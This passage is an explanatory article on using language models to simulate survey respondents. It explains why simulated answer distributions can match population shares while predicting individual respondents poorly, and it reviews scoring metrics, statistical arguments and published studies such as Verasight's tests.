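# Why language models can match population-level opinion distributions while mispredicting individual respondents

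## Survey simulation by language models and how it is scored

Survey simulation is the use of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer survey questions in place of people. A researcher gives the model a written description of a person, called a persona, along with a survey question, and records the answer the model predicts. Survey researchers call a question and its answer options an item. The answers collected from hundreds or thousands of personas form a silicon sample. Some personas contain only a few demographic facts, while others contain a long record of one real person's earlier answers. A model that uses such a record to predict that person's further answers is called a digital twin.

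Attempts to simulate an electorate long predate language models. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, sorted American voters into types, predicted how each type would respond, and advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign (Dahiya, *Mind the Gaps*, 2026). Current work owes much to a 2023 paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, which introduced the term "silicon sample" and used "algorithmic fidelity" for the match between a model's answer distributions and those of human subgroups.

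### Why anyone wants simulated respondents

Few people now agree to take surveys. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, sent a survey to 5,602 members of its standing panel, and 92% answered. But many people Pew had tried to recruit never joined the panel, and others had since left it. The response rate including both groups was 3%, according to Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026).

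Low response makes good surveys expensive. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, explains that Pew draws home addresses at random, writes to people by post, and lets them answer by web or phone, all of which costs money. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), a column on the aggregator site QOSHE, reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Even trying out a questionnaire is slow. Slides from the National Academies list $20,000 for a four-week survey and suggest testing new questions on simulated respondents before fielding them.

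Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported that the startup Simile had reached a $2 billion valuation on the promise of AI twins that companies can survey in place of ordinary market research. Political campaigns are another possible market. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discussed focus groups made up of hundreds or thousands of simulated voters. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, asked whether silicon samples could mimic the respondents of pre-election polls in the 2026 US midterms. By October of that year, Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, could point to hundreds of research papers on the method.

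In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight compared synthetic polls with the outcomes of 14 Senate races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the result. The synthetic polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for same-day averages of ordinary polls. Kennedy would object to synthetic polls even if they were accurate, because in her view the point of polling is to ask real people for their views. Recht draws a related distinction between forecasting, where any model that predicts well will do, and measurement, where the number has to be tied to something that exists in people.

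How accurate a simulation needs to be depends on its use. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, list among the proposed uses simulating hard-to-reach groups and filling in answers that a particular person never gave. The first requires the simulated group to resemble the real group as a whole, while the second requires each answer to match what that person would have said.

### From a survey record to a prompt

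A survey record is one row in a data file, with a column for each thing the respondent reported. To turn it into a persona, the researcher writes a template with gaps, and a program fills them from the row. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, used such templates for four surveys, including the 2016 American National Election Study with 4,270 respondents. The template for the election study is in the first person. It gives race, ideology, party, churchgoing, age, gender, interest in politics and home state in one short sentence each, then ends with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", which the model has to complete. A separate instruction has the model act as a political scientist predicting the response and lists the options it may choose from.

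Here is an invented case. Suppose a row reads: age 58, female, Ohio, independent, moderate, churchgoing blank. The item asks whether the government should spend more on public transport. The prompt would be:

> I am 58 years old. I am a woman. I am from Ohio. Politically, I am an independent. Ideologically, I am moderate. Asked whether the government should spend more on public transport, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), I chose

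The program omits the sentence about church because the record lacks that information. It also withholds the woman's real answer on public transport, which is later compared with the simulated one. The program repeats this for every row, so that each human respondent has a simulated counterpart. The researcher can then compare the two sets of answers in aggregate or pair by pair.

Some studies never pair a simulated answer with a real respondent's. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models to simulate an answer from a group, such as Democrats. In some runs they also supplied the group's real answer distributions on the five most similar questions. Because these prompts describe only a group, the output can be compared with the answers of Democrats overall, but not with those of any particular Democrat.

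### Three ways to get an answer

The simplest method is to sample one reply per persona. If the model returns "4", the researcher records 4 as that persona's answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the reply is. At zero, the model gives the option it rates most probable, and at higher values it sometimes gives another. Ahnert and colleagues restricted the model's vocabulary to the valid options to prevent free-text replies.

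The second method uses the probabilities behind the model's reply instead of the reply itself. A language model writes by computing, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The researcher looks up the tokens that stand for the answer options and might find 0.50 on "4", 0.30 on "3" and the rest on other tokens. In a question on vote choice, tokens such as "donald" and "Tru" both indicate Donald Trump, so Ahnert and colleagues added their probabilities together. However, some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, so an option may have no reported probability. And if the model was about to begin with "My answer is", it has put its probability on "My", and the researcher can't learn from that which option it would choose.

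The third method is to ask the model to write out the distribution, such as "1: 5%, 2: 15%, 3: 30%, 4: 35%, 5: 15%", either for a group or for one persona whose answer is uncertain.

These methods can give different results, even for the same model and question. Meister and colleagues showed this by stating a biased coin's chance of heads in the prompt and asking the model to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for the heads and tails tokens were far from the stated chance. A distribution written out in text and a string of 30 simulated flips were both much closer.

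Researchers must also choose how to turn a model's probabilities into survey results. Suppose a model gives each of 100 personas a 60% chance of answering "yes". Averaging the probabilities gives 60% yes, while taking each persona's most probable answer gives 100% yes. Ahnert and colleagues averaged the probabilities when they scored groups and took the most probable answer when they scored individuals.

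### Three levels at which a simulation can be right

Ahn and colleagues start from a simple split. The average human answer to an item is the item mean. A person's answer is the item mean plus that person's deviation from it:

answer = item mean + deviation

If the mean answer on public transport is 3 and the woman from Ohio answered 5, her deviation is +2. This split between the mean and individual deviations defines three levels of fidelity.

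- Item-mean fidelity: the average of the predictions for an item equals the average of the human answers.
- Distributional fidelity: the predictions also spread around their mean as widely as the human answers do, and with the same shape.
- Individual fidelity: each person's predicted deviation also matches that person's own deviation.

Aggregate fidelity is a convenient name for the first two levels, since both concern the group. An invented example with five respondents shows how a model can score well at one level and poorly at another.

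| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Flat predictions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scrambled predictions | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Narrow predictions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

All three sets of predictions get the item mean right. Only the scrambled set matches the human distribution, with one person at each point of the scale. The narrow set best distinguishes Ana from Ed but contains no strong views. Predictions in this field commonly vary less than human answers, a pattern called variance compression.

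### The scores

Two scores compare distributions. Total variation distance takes the share of people choosing each option, in the human data and in the model's, and adds up half the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$, and $q_k$ is the model's share. If 60% of people say yes and the model's share is 70%, the distance is 0.10, so a tenth of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to agree. A distance of 0 means the distributions match exactly, and 1 means they don't overlap at all.

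Total variation ignores the order of the options. If every human answers 4, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 1 both have a total variation of 1 from the human distribution. The 1-Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 for the model that always answers 5 and 3 for the model that always answers 1. Ahnert and colleagues accordingly used total variation for votes and Wasserstein distance for agree–disagree scales.

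The remaining scores compare each prediction with the answer of the person it was meant for. Percent agreement is the share of predictions that match exactly. It can be misleadingly high when one option dominates. If 90% of people say yes, a model that always says yes scores 90%. Ahnert and colleagues therefore preferred the macro-averaged F1 score, which rates the model on each option separately, counting both false hits and misses, and then averages the results. The model that always says yes gets about 0.95 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so about 0.47 overall.

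Mean absolute error is the average gap between prediction and answer in scale points, so near misses count as smaller errors than distant ones. Many studies convert it to an accuracy by dividing it by the scale's range and subtracting the result from one. In Dahiya's example, which uses a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 is an error of one step out of six, which gives an accuracy of 0.833.

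Correlation across people on one item measures whether people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the predictions do not track who answered higher or lower. It ignores the overall size of the deviations from the mean, so a model's predictions can correlate well with the answers and still be too close to the mean for everyone.

| Score | Flat | Scrambled | Narrow |
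|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (0 is best) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wasserstein, in scale points (0 is best) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Percent agreement | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy from absolute error | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correlation across people | undefined | 0 | 0.95 |

The flat predictions contain no information about any of the five people, yet their accuracy is 0.70. Dahiya, whose company builds simulated audiences for customers, calls this kind of accuracy the field's settled measure of individual fidelity, but adds that it needs to be paired with a check on the spread of the answers. Ahn and colleagues seem clearly right that accuracy cannot show individual fidelity unless one also reports what a same-for-everyone prediction would have scored. For that comparison they use the item-mean baseline, which gives each person the average answer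 of the other respondents.

Correlation can be similarly misleading when computed over many items at once. Nearly everyone reports brushing their teeth and few report enjoying the dentist, so a model that reproduces only these differences between items can still correlate with people's answers. To avoid this, one can compute the correlation within each item, or subtract each item's mean human answer from both the answers and the predictions before pooling them. Ahn and colleagues do the latter, square the resulting correlation, and call the result de-meaned R².

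Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used model predictions in place of human answers. By their criteria, 35 tested nothing more detailed than item means, and 11 tested distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, but none reported the item-mean baseline.

### The puzzle

When a researcher builds a silicon sample persona by persona, the sample's distribution is a tally of individual predictions. That tally can come close to the human distribution even when the model predicts individuals poorly. According to Ahn and colleagues, the few studies that report correlations across people on single items find typical values between roughly 0.03 and 0.29, and a paper from October 2026 is titled *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). The tally is not always close to the human distribution,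 however. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report for Pew that synthetic surveys built from digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. An explanation therefore has to cover both how a model can get a population roughly right while getting its members wrong and why it gets the population right only some of the time.

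## Why the right distribution can come with the wrong individuals

Randomly shuffling the answers to one survey item among 1,000 respondents doesn't change the item's marginal distribution, meaning the share of people who chose each answer. But the answer next to each name now comes from a random respondent. Doing the same to every other item preserves every marginal distribution and removes all information about who said what. Ahn and colleagues apply this argument to language models, noting that shuffling a model's predictions among people preserves item-mean and distributional fidelity but destroys individual fidelity.

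Suppose the item asks whether the government should spend more on public transport, yes or no. Half of the 1,000 people live in cities (group A), and 80% of them say yes. The other half live in the countryside (group B), and 40% of them say yes. That makes 600 yeses in total, or 60%. After the shuffle, everyone has the same 60% chance of a yes next to their name, whatever they really said. On average the result looks like this:

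| | Shuffled yes | Shuffled no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really said yes | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Really said no | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The shuffled answer is right for 520 people (360 + 160), and its correlation with the real answer is 0.

The totals at the edges of the table only loosely limit the four numbers inside it. If 600 of 1,000 people say yes and a simulation also produces 600 yeses, anywhere from 200 to 600 people could have a yes in both. Agreement could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the totals aren't enough to work out which. But if every individual answer is right, the distribution must be right too.

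Ahn and colleagues also ran the shuffle on real predictions, which GPT-4.1 had made from long personas for participants in 18 studies. They reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study. The de-meaned R² was 4.44% when the predictions were matched to the right participants, and it never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 reassignments. So the predictions contained some information about individual participants, though not much. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* builds a baseline from the same idea. The baseline draws each answer independently from the human shares, so it matches every item's distribution without simulating any real respondent.

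### Four ways to simulate the same population

Suppose a simulator must answer for each of the 1,000 people, given only each person's group. It could draw each answer at random using the true rate for the person's group, so that someone in group A gets a yes with probability 0.8. It could also draw every answer at random using the national rate of 60%. A cruder rule is to answer yes every time, since yes is the most common answer in the country. Finally, the simulator could give each person the majority answer of their group, which is yes in group A and no in group B.

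| Rule | Agreement | Correlation | Yes, total | Yes, group A | Yes, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 100% | 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Draw from group rates | 60% | 0.17 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Draw from national rate | 52% | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always yes | 60% | undefined | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group's majority answer | 70% | 0.41 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

In group A, a random draw matches the real answer when both are yes (0.8 × 0.8) or both are no (0.2 × 0.2), which happens 68% of the time. In group B, they match 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), so the average of the two groups is 60%. The majority rule is correct for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, or 70% of everyone.

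Drawing from the group rates produces a silicon sample that would pass any comparison of distributions on this item, nationally or within each group, but gives the wrong answer for 400 of 1,000 people. It matches individual answers no better than always answering yes, which would turn a 60/40 split into 100/0.

The national draw also gets the total right, but it erases the 40-point gap between city and countryside. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a model that put group A at 70% and group B at 50% would still give 60% overall. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a model is right about subgroups, let alone individuals.

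The majority rule does best on both individual measures. But a researcher who had only its answers would conclude that the country is evenly split, that everyone in the cities wants more spending, and that nobody in the countryside does.

### How much a persona can reveal

Why can't a cleverer rule get well above 70%? Two people in group A look identical to a simulator that has only their group, and if one said yes and the other no, no amount of skill will tell them apart. The law of total variance puts a number on this:

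$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $X$ is everything in the persona. $E[Y \mid X]$ is the average answer among people who share a persona. The first term on the right measures how much those averages vary across personas. The second measures how much answers vary among people with the same persona.

In the transport example, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The group averages, 0.8 and 0.4, each lie 0.2 from the overall average of 0.6, so the first term is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within the groups is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for B, which averages to 0.20. Group membership accounts for 0.04 of the 0.24, or one sixth of the variance, and no predictor that uses only the group can explain more. The highest correlation such a predictor can reach is the square root of one sixth,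 about 0.41, which the majority rule already achieves.

Demographic facts often leave far more of the variation in people's answers unexplained than this. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used data on 42 items from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. A regression on five demographic facts had a median multiple correlation of 0.210 with people's answers within a country, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. (A multiple correlation is the correlation between the answers and the best weighted combination of the facts.) A more flexible method or a sixth fact might explain more, but the result gives an idea of how little a short persona can reveal about attitudes.

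Adding facts to the persona raises the cap. Suppose the persona also records whether someone commutes by train, as half of each group does. In group A, 95% of train commuters and 65% of the others say yes. In group B, the figures are 60% and 20%. The persona now accounts for 30% of the variance instead of 17%. Random draws from these finer rates agree with 66% of people instead of 60%, and the best guess is right for 75% instead of 70%. Yet the random draws still total 60% yes, so a researcher who checked only the total would not see the improvement.

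Some of the remaining error would persist with any persona, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The only way to measure how much is to ask the same people again.

The cap on individual accuracy doesn't limit accuracy about the population. To reproduce the 60% figure, a simulator needs only each group's size and rate of yes answers, not who within the group says yes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) makes a related point, calling subgroup averages a fundamentally easier target than simulated individuals, which require something like the whole spread of views within the group.

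### Best guesses and faithful draws

The majority rule gets more people right than the group draw, but only the group draw gets the distribution right. To show that 20% of group A says no, a simulator has to assign a no to 100 of the group's 500 members, and it has no way to pick the right 100. Each no it assigns is right with probability 0.2, whereas a yes would have been right with probability 0.8. In group B it has to assign 200 yeses, each right with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. Those losses reduce agreement from 70% to 60%. A simulator that maximizes individual accuracy never gives anyone the less likely answer, so the minority disappears from each group.

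Statisticians know this problem from missing data. When some people skip a question, an analyst can fill the gaps with predicted values, which is called imputation. In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, van Buuren (2026) simulated data in which half the outcome values were missing and the available facts explained only 20% of the variance. He filled the gaps either with the best guess or with the best guess plus random noise of the right size.

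| | True value | Best guess | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Cases above the true top-10% cutoff | 10% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation of the outcome with its main predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error of the filled-in values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The best guesses removed nearly half of the extreme cases and made the outcome look more closely tied to its predictor than it was. Half the values in those files were still real, so a file made up entirely of best guesses would have an even narrower spread. The random draws corrected these distortions but had twice the squared error. The textbook section *Imputation is not prediction* gives a similar simulation, with a typical error of 0.725 for the best guess and 1.025 for the draw, so the draw's squared error is again twice as large. It advises against choosing an imputation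 method by how well it recovers the true values, because that test favours the method that gives biased estimates of the population.

*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) studies this factor of two in image restoration, where a program rebuilds a picture from a degraded copy. The guess with the lowest mean squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by probability. Drawing one possible original at random, with the right probabilities, reproduces the distribution of real pictures but exactly doubles the error. The same rule applies to the transport example. Predicting 0.8 for everyone in group A and 0.4 for everyone in group B gives a mean squared error of 0.20. Drawing each person's yes or no from those rates gives an error of 0.40, which is also the share of people predicted wrongly, since answers are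 coded 1 and 0.

Doubling the error is often more than one has to pay, however. Freirich and colleagues proved that the lowest possible error, for a given mismatch $P$ between the two distributions, is

$$D(P) = D^* + (P^* - P)^2 \quad \text{for } P \le P^*$$

$D^*$ is the error of the best guess, and $P^*$ is the mismatch between the distribution of best guesses and the real one, measured with a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares how far each answer has to move. In the transport example, $D^*$ is 0.20 and $P^*$ squared is 0.12, so a simulator can match the 60/40 total exactly with an error of 0.32 instead of 0.40. It assigns a yes to everyone in group A and to 100 random members of group B, which produces the correct total of 600 yeses and the right answer for 68% of people.

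But these answers exaggerate the difference between the groups. Group A appears to be 100% in favour and group B 20%, a gap of 80 points where the real gap is 40. This exaggeration is the easiest way to get the total right here. A silicon sample with an accurate total and respectable individual scores could have the same flaw, and a researcher would have to look at the subgroups to find out.

The conflict exists only because each person has to receive one definite answer. A simulator could report a probability for each person, 0.8 or 0.4. Averaging these probabilities gives the right total and the right group figures, and their correlation with the real answers is 0.41, the highest possible. Ahnert and colleagues' separate scoring rules for groups and individuals are similar to this, and are a sensible way to get the best performance from a model at each level. But a model can then score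 well at both levels even if no single set of simulated answers that someone could download and analyse does. The conflict also matters less as personas become more informative. If a persona determined every answer, the best guess and the random draw would be the same.

Several results suggest that language models behave more like the majority rule than like the faithful draw. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked to sample from seven different distributions gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that a persona prompt tends to bring out the view most commonly associated with a group, which makes groups look more uniform than they are. The same paper found that simulated opinions are often inconsistent across levels of aggregation. The majority rule has the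 same defect, since it gives 100% yes when applied to the whole country but 50% when applied group by group.

Some of the narrowing would probably appear with any method that predicts individuals from limited information. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), conventional models trained on survey data also produced answers with too little spread. The language models were less accurate on individual answers, but the diversity of their answers was more realistic.

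*Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) found a similar pattern using data from the 2020 American National Election Studies. It compared the language model Gemma 3 12B with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on ten political and social questions. Given the same facts about each respondent, the forest usually predicted individuals at least as well as Gemma, while Gemma often came closer to the distribution of answers. When both had only demographic facts, however, the forest was much closer to the real distribution on gun regulation, climate change and the economy.

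The forest started with an advantage because it had learned from two thirds of the survey's respondents, while Gemma had learned from none. The trade-off between making best guesses and making faithful draws can explain only part of the difference between them, because the researchers ran Gemma at a low temperature so that it would give its most probable answer.

A model's predictions can become more spread out without becoming faithful draws. A faithful draw needs the right probabilities for each person, but badly wrong probabilities can also produce random variation of the right overall size. Ahn and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on people's survey answers brought the spread of its predictions close to the human one but made the predictions less informative about individuals.

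### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A sample with 400 wrong answers can have a correct total while one with 300 wrong answers is off by 10 points, because the error in the total depends only on the difference between the number of false yeses and false noes. When a simulator draws answers from the group rates, about 200 people who said yes get a no and about 200 who said no get a yes, so the errors cancel. The majority rule gives a false yes to 100 people in group A and a false no to 200 in group B, which leaves the total 100 yeses short.

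The majority rule's errors would also cancel with different numbers. If only 20% of group B said yes, the true total would be 50%. The rule would wrongly predict no for 100 people in B and yes for 100 people in A, so its total would be exactly right, even though it would still predict the same answer for everyone in each group. This is one way a model can match a population on some items and miss it on others without changing how it answers.

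Errors cancel in the same way on a scale with more than two options. Suppose predictions on a 0–100 scale are typically off by 30 points (their errors have a standard deviation of 30), some too high and some too low, and one person's error is unrelated to another's. The error in the average of $n$ predictions is then about $30/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 people that is just under 1 point, so the average can be excellent even when the predictions are close to useless for any one person.

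Everything depends on the errors being unconnected. Add a bias $b$ that all the simulated people share, and the typical error of the average becomes

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the individual errors, 30 points here. With a shared bias of 5 points, the average over 1,000 people is off by about 5.1 points, and over a million people by 5.0. The same bias is almost invisible in the individual predictions, where it raises the typical error from 30 points to 30.4. So averages can hide large individual errors, and individual scores can hide a bias that ruins the average.

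Shared bias is a particular worry with silicon samples because one model generates every response. A thousand people who misunderstand a question will mostly do so in different ways, whereas a model given a thousand personas may well make the same mistake each time. In Wang's main set-up, in which the language model Qwen answered in the first person, the simulated averages were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and up to 1.40 in Bulgaria. Each country had 685 simulated respondents, and adding more would not have corrected this bias.

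Adding simulated respondents can make matters worse, because it can make a wrong estimate look precise. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question on which the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%. With only a few simulated answers, the confidence interval (the range of plausible values) is wide and includes 40%. With about 18 or more, it narrows around 60% and excludes 40%. The usual remedy is to collect some human answers as well and use them to estimate the bias.

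### Robinson's warning about groups and individuals

Sociologists encountered the gap between groups and individuals long before language models existed. In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among people with correlations among places, which he called "ecological" correlations. For individuals, he correlated being illiterate with being Black, and then with being born abroad. For places, he correlated the percentage of residents who were illiterate with the percentage who were Black, and then with the percentage who were foreign-born, first across the Census Bureau's nine groups of states and then across the 48 individual states.

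| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation across places greatly exaggerated the link between race and illiteracy among individuals. For foreign birth, the correlation across states had the wrong sign. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the United States. But immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate, so states with many immigrants had less illiteracy. A 2011 correction to the state data changed the correlation from −0.526 to −0.46, which is still negative. Anyone who inferred individual literacy from the state data would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. This kind of mistake has been called the ecological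 fallacy since 1958.

Robinson explained it with the same logic as the shuffle. Each state has a two-by-two table that counts people by whether they are literate and whether they are native or foreign-born. The correlation across states uses only the row and column totals, while the correlation among individuals depends on the counts inside the tables. Many different sets of counts fit the same totals, so one correlation does not determine the other.

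A silicon sample fits this pattern if Robinson's two traits are replaced with a person's real answer and the simulated one. The human and simulated shares of yeses are the table's row and column totals, while agreement person by person depends on the cells inside. The closest parallel is Wang's comparison across 30 countries, which correlated simulated averages with real averages across countries, and simulated answers with real answers among people in the same country. The correlation across countries was moderate for the typical item, and the correlation within countries was close to zero.

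Robinson's result is only partly comparable to a silicon sample. Both of his correlations were accurate for the same Americans, and they differed because of where people lived. In a silicon sample, one of the two variables being correlated is the model's prediction, so the individual correlation can also be weak because the persona contains too little information, the person answers inconsistently, or the model uses the information poorly. Robinson's totals were also census counts, whereas a model's totals may be wrong.

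Researchers testing language models also have a practical advantage over the sociologists Robinson criticised, who relied on correlations between places because they had no data on individuals. A researcher who builds personas from a survey usually has each person's real answer in the same file and can compare it directly with the simulated one.

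## Studies that compare answer distributions

Argyle and colleagues, whose 2023 paper coined the term "silicon samples", tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the American National Election Studies from 2012 to 2020. They gave the model short written descriptions of thousands of respondents and had it predict each person's vote for president. The predictions matched the real votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's report on the 2026 Senate races. They claimed that a model given the right descriptions could show "algorithmic fidelity", which meant reproducing how ideas, attitudes and social background go together in each part of the population, as well as producing accurate totals.

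Vote choice is unusually easy to predict, so a 90% match on it is weaker evidence of high individual fidelity than it appears. The descriptions included party and ideology, and about nine in ten American partisans vote for their own party's candidate. A rule that predicted this vote for every partisan would be about as accurate among partisans. Answers to most survey questions can't be predicted this well with such a simple rule, and later studies found a weaker match on those questions.

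### Good averages and narrow spreads

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. They compared the models' answer distributions with those of 60 US demographic groups, using a score based on the Wasserstein distance. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the prompt told the model which group to answer for. The groups the models represented worst included people over 65 and widowed people.

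Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found a closer match on averages. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the age, race, income, party, ideology and other characteristics of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. For each respondent, they had the model generate 30 sets of ratings of social and political groups, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Across the 11 groups in the main analysis, every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the simulated averages ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the human ones.

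However, one standard deviation is a generous margin, roughly 20 points out of 100 on these scales. The simulated ratings also varied too little, especially those of racial and religious groups, so someone who used them to plan a survey would interview far too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to interview to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. They got 33 from the simulated data and nearly ten times as many from the human data.

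They then ran the same regressions on both sets of answers, which revealed differences that the averages didn't show. Each coefficient measures how much a rating changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay fixed. About 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the simulated and human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So for roughly 15% of all the coefficients, a researcher using the simulated data would have gotten the direction of the relationship wrong.

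The same prompt also gave different distributions in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had changed the model in between. This instability may be fading. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study in which Jahn and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic versions with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could be consistent from week to week without matching the human answers equally well, so repeatability is no evidence of accuracy.

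### From presidential approval to unfamiliar questions

The most detailed recent figures come from Verasight, which has published a series of tests since August 2025. The first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), built personas from the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents. GPT-4o-mini missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points. Other models did much worse, with average errors as high as 23 points. On a new question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more housing, GPT-4o-mini's answers favored the less popular side and included almost no "don't know" responses.

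Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* moved beyond politics, with 2,000 respondents and the newer GPT-5.2. On 52 questions about subjects such as health care, education and technology, the average error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. The questions had about six options each, so the total variation distance on a typical question is about 0.43, which means that more than two fifths of the simulated answers would have to change to match the human distribution.

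In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (June 2026), Morris, Leff and Enns describe Verasight's attempt to build the strongest digital twins it could. The researchers began with 1,000 adult citizens from US census records, which contain demographic but no political information. They used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then reasoned through each profile step by step and gave a probability for every answer option on 16 questions. The researchers weighted the results to match the census and the political make-up of the real interviews.

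The average error was 6.6 points per option, but it varied about sevenfold between questions. The table shows 10 of the 16 questions, with total variation in percentage points in the last column.

| Question | Options | Average error per option | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress (the "generic ballot") | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Iran operation a good or bad use of money | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
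| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Higher taxes on corporations and the rich | 6 | 6.1 | 18 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Openness to a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |

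The first two results are very good, with errors of around 2 points, close to what an ordinary poll would produce. Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real interviews and measured how far these samples differed from the full data. For a share near 45%, chance alone moves a poll of that size by about 1.3 points on average. At the bottom of the table, nearly a third of the answers are in the wrong place.

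### Why familiar questions do best

Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote together account for over 95% of the variance in presidential approval and the generic ballot. A simulator that has the right numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and has learned how each side feels about Trump, is therefore very unlikely to miss the total. In this test, the numbers of partisans came from real interviews, and the model could have learned how they felt from thousands of published polls. The prompt also suggested "don't know" rates of 2 to 5% on approval and vote choice, and 18 to 35% on obscure policies. Much of the accuracy on approval and the generic ballot therefore came from surveys that real people had already answered.

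The Venezuela question had neither advantage, because the strike took place after the model's training and party only weakly predicts how closely someone has followed the news. The Iran question was also about military action, but it asked for a judgement on which the parties divide, and the error was much smaller. This suggests that even a fairly new question can be easy for a model if party determines the answer.

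Deportation fits this explanation less well. Few issues have been more prominent or more partisan, yet the model's predictions were off by 9.2 points per option. The wording may have mattered, because the question covered deporting all undocumented immigrants, regardless of whether they had committed other crimes or how long they had been in the country. Many people who favour deportation in general might hesitate at that. A model that relied on familiar party positions would fail to predict their hesitation, though nothing in the test identifies this as the cause.

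Silicon samples come closest to real polls on questions that have already been polled many times. This limits how much money they can save, because a company or campaign usually pays for a survey to learn something that nobody has asked about yet.

### More respondents and more information

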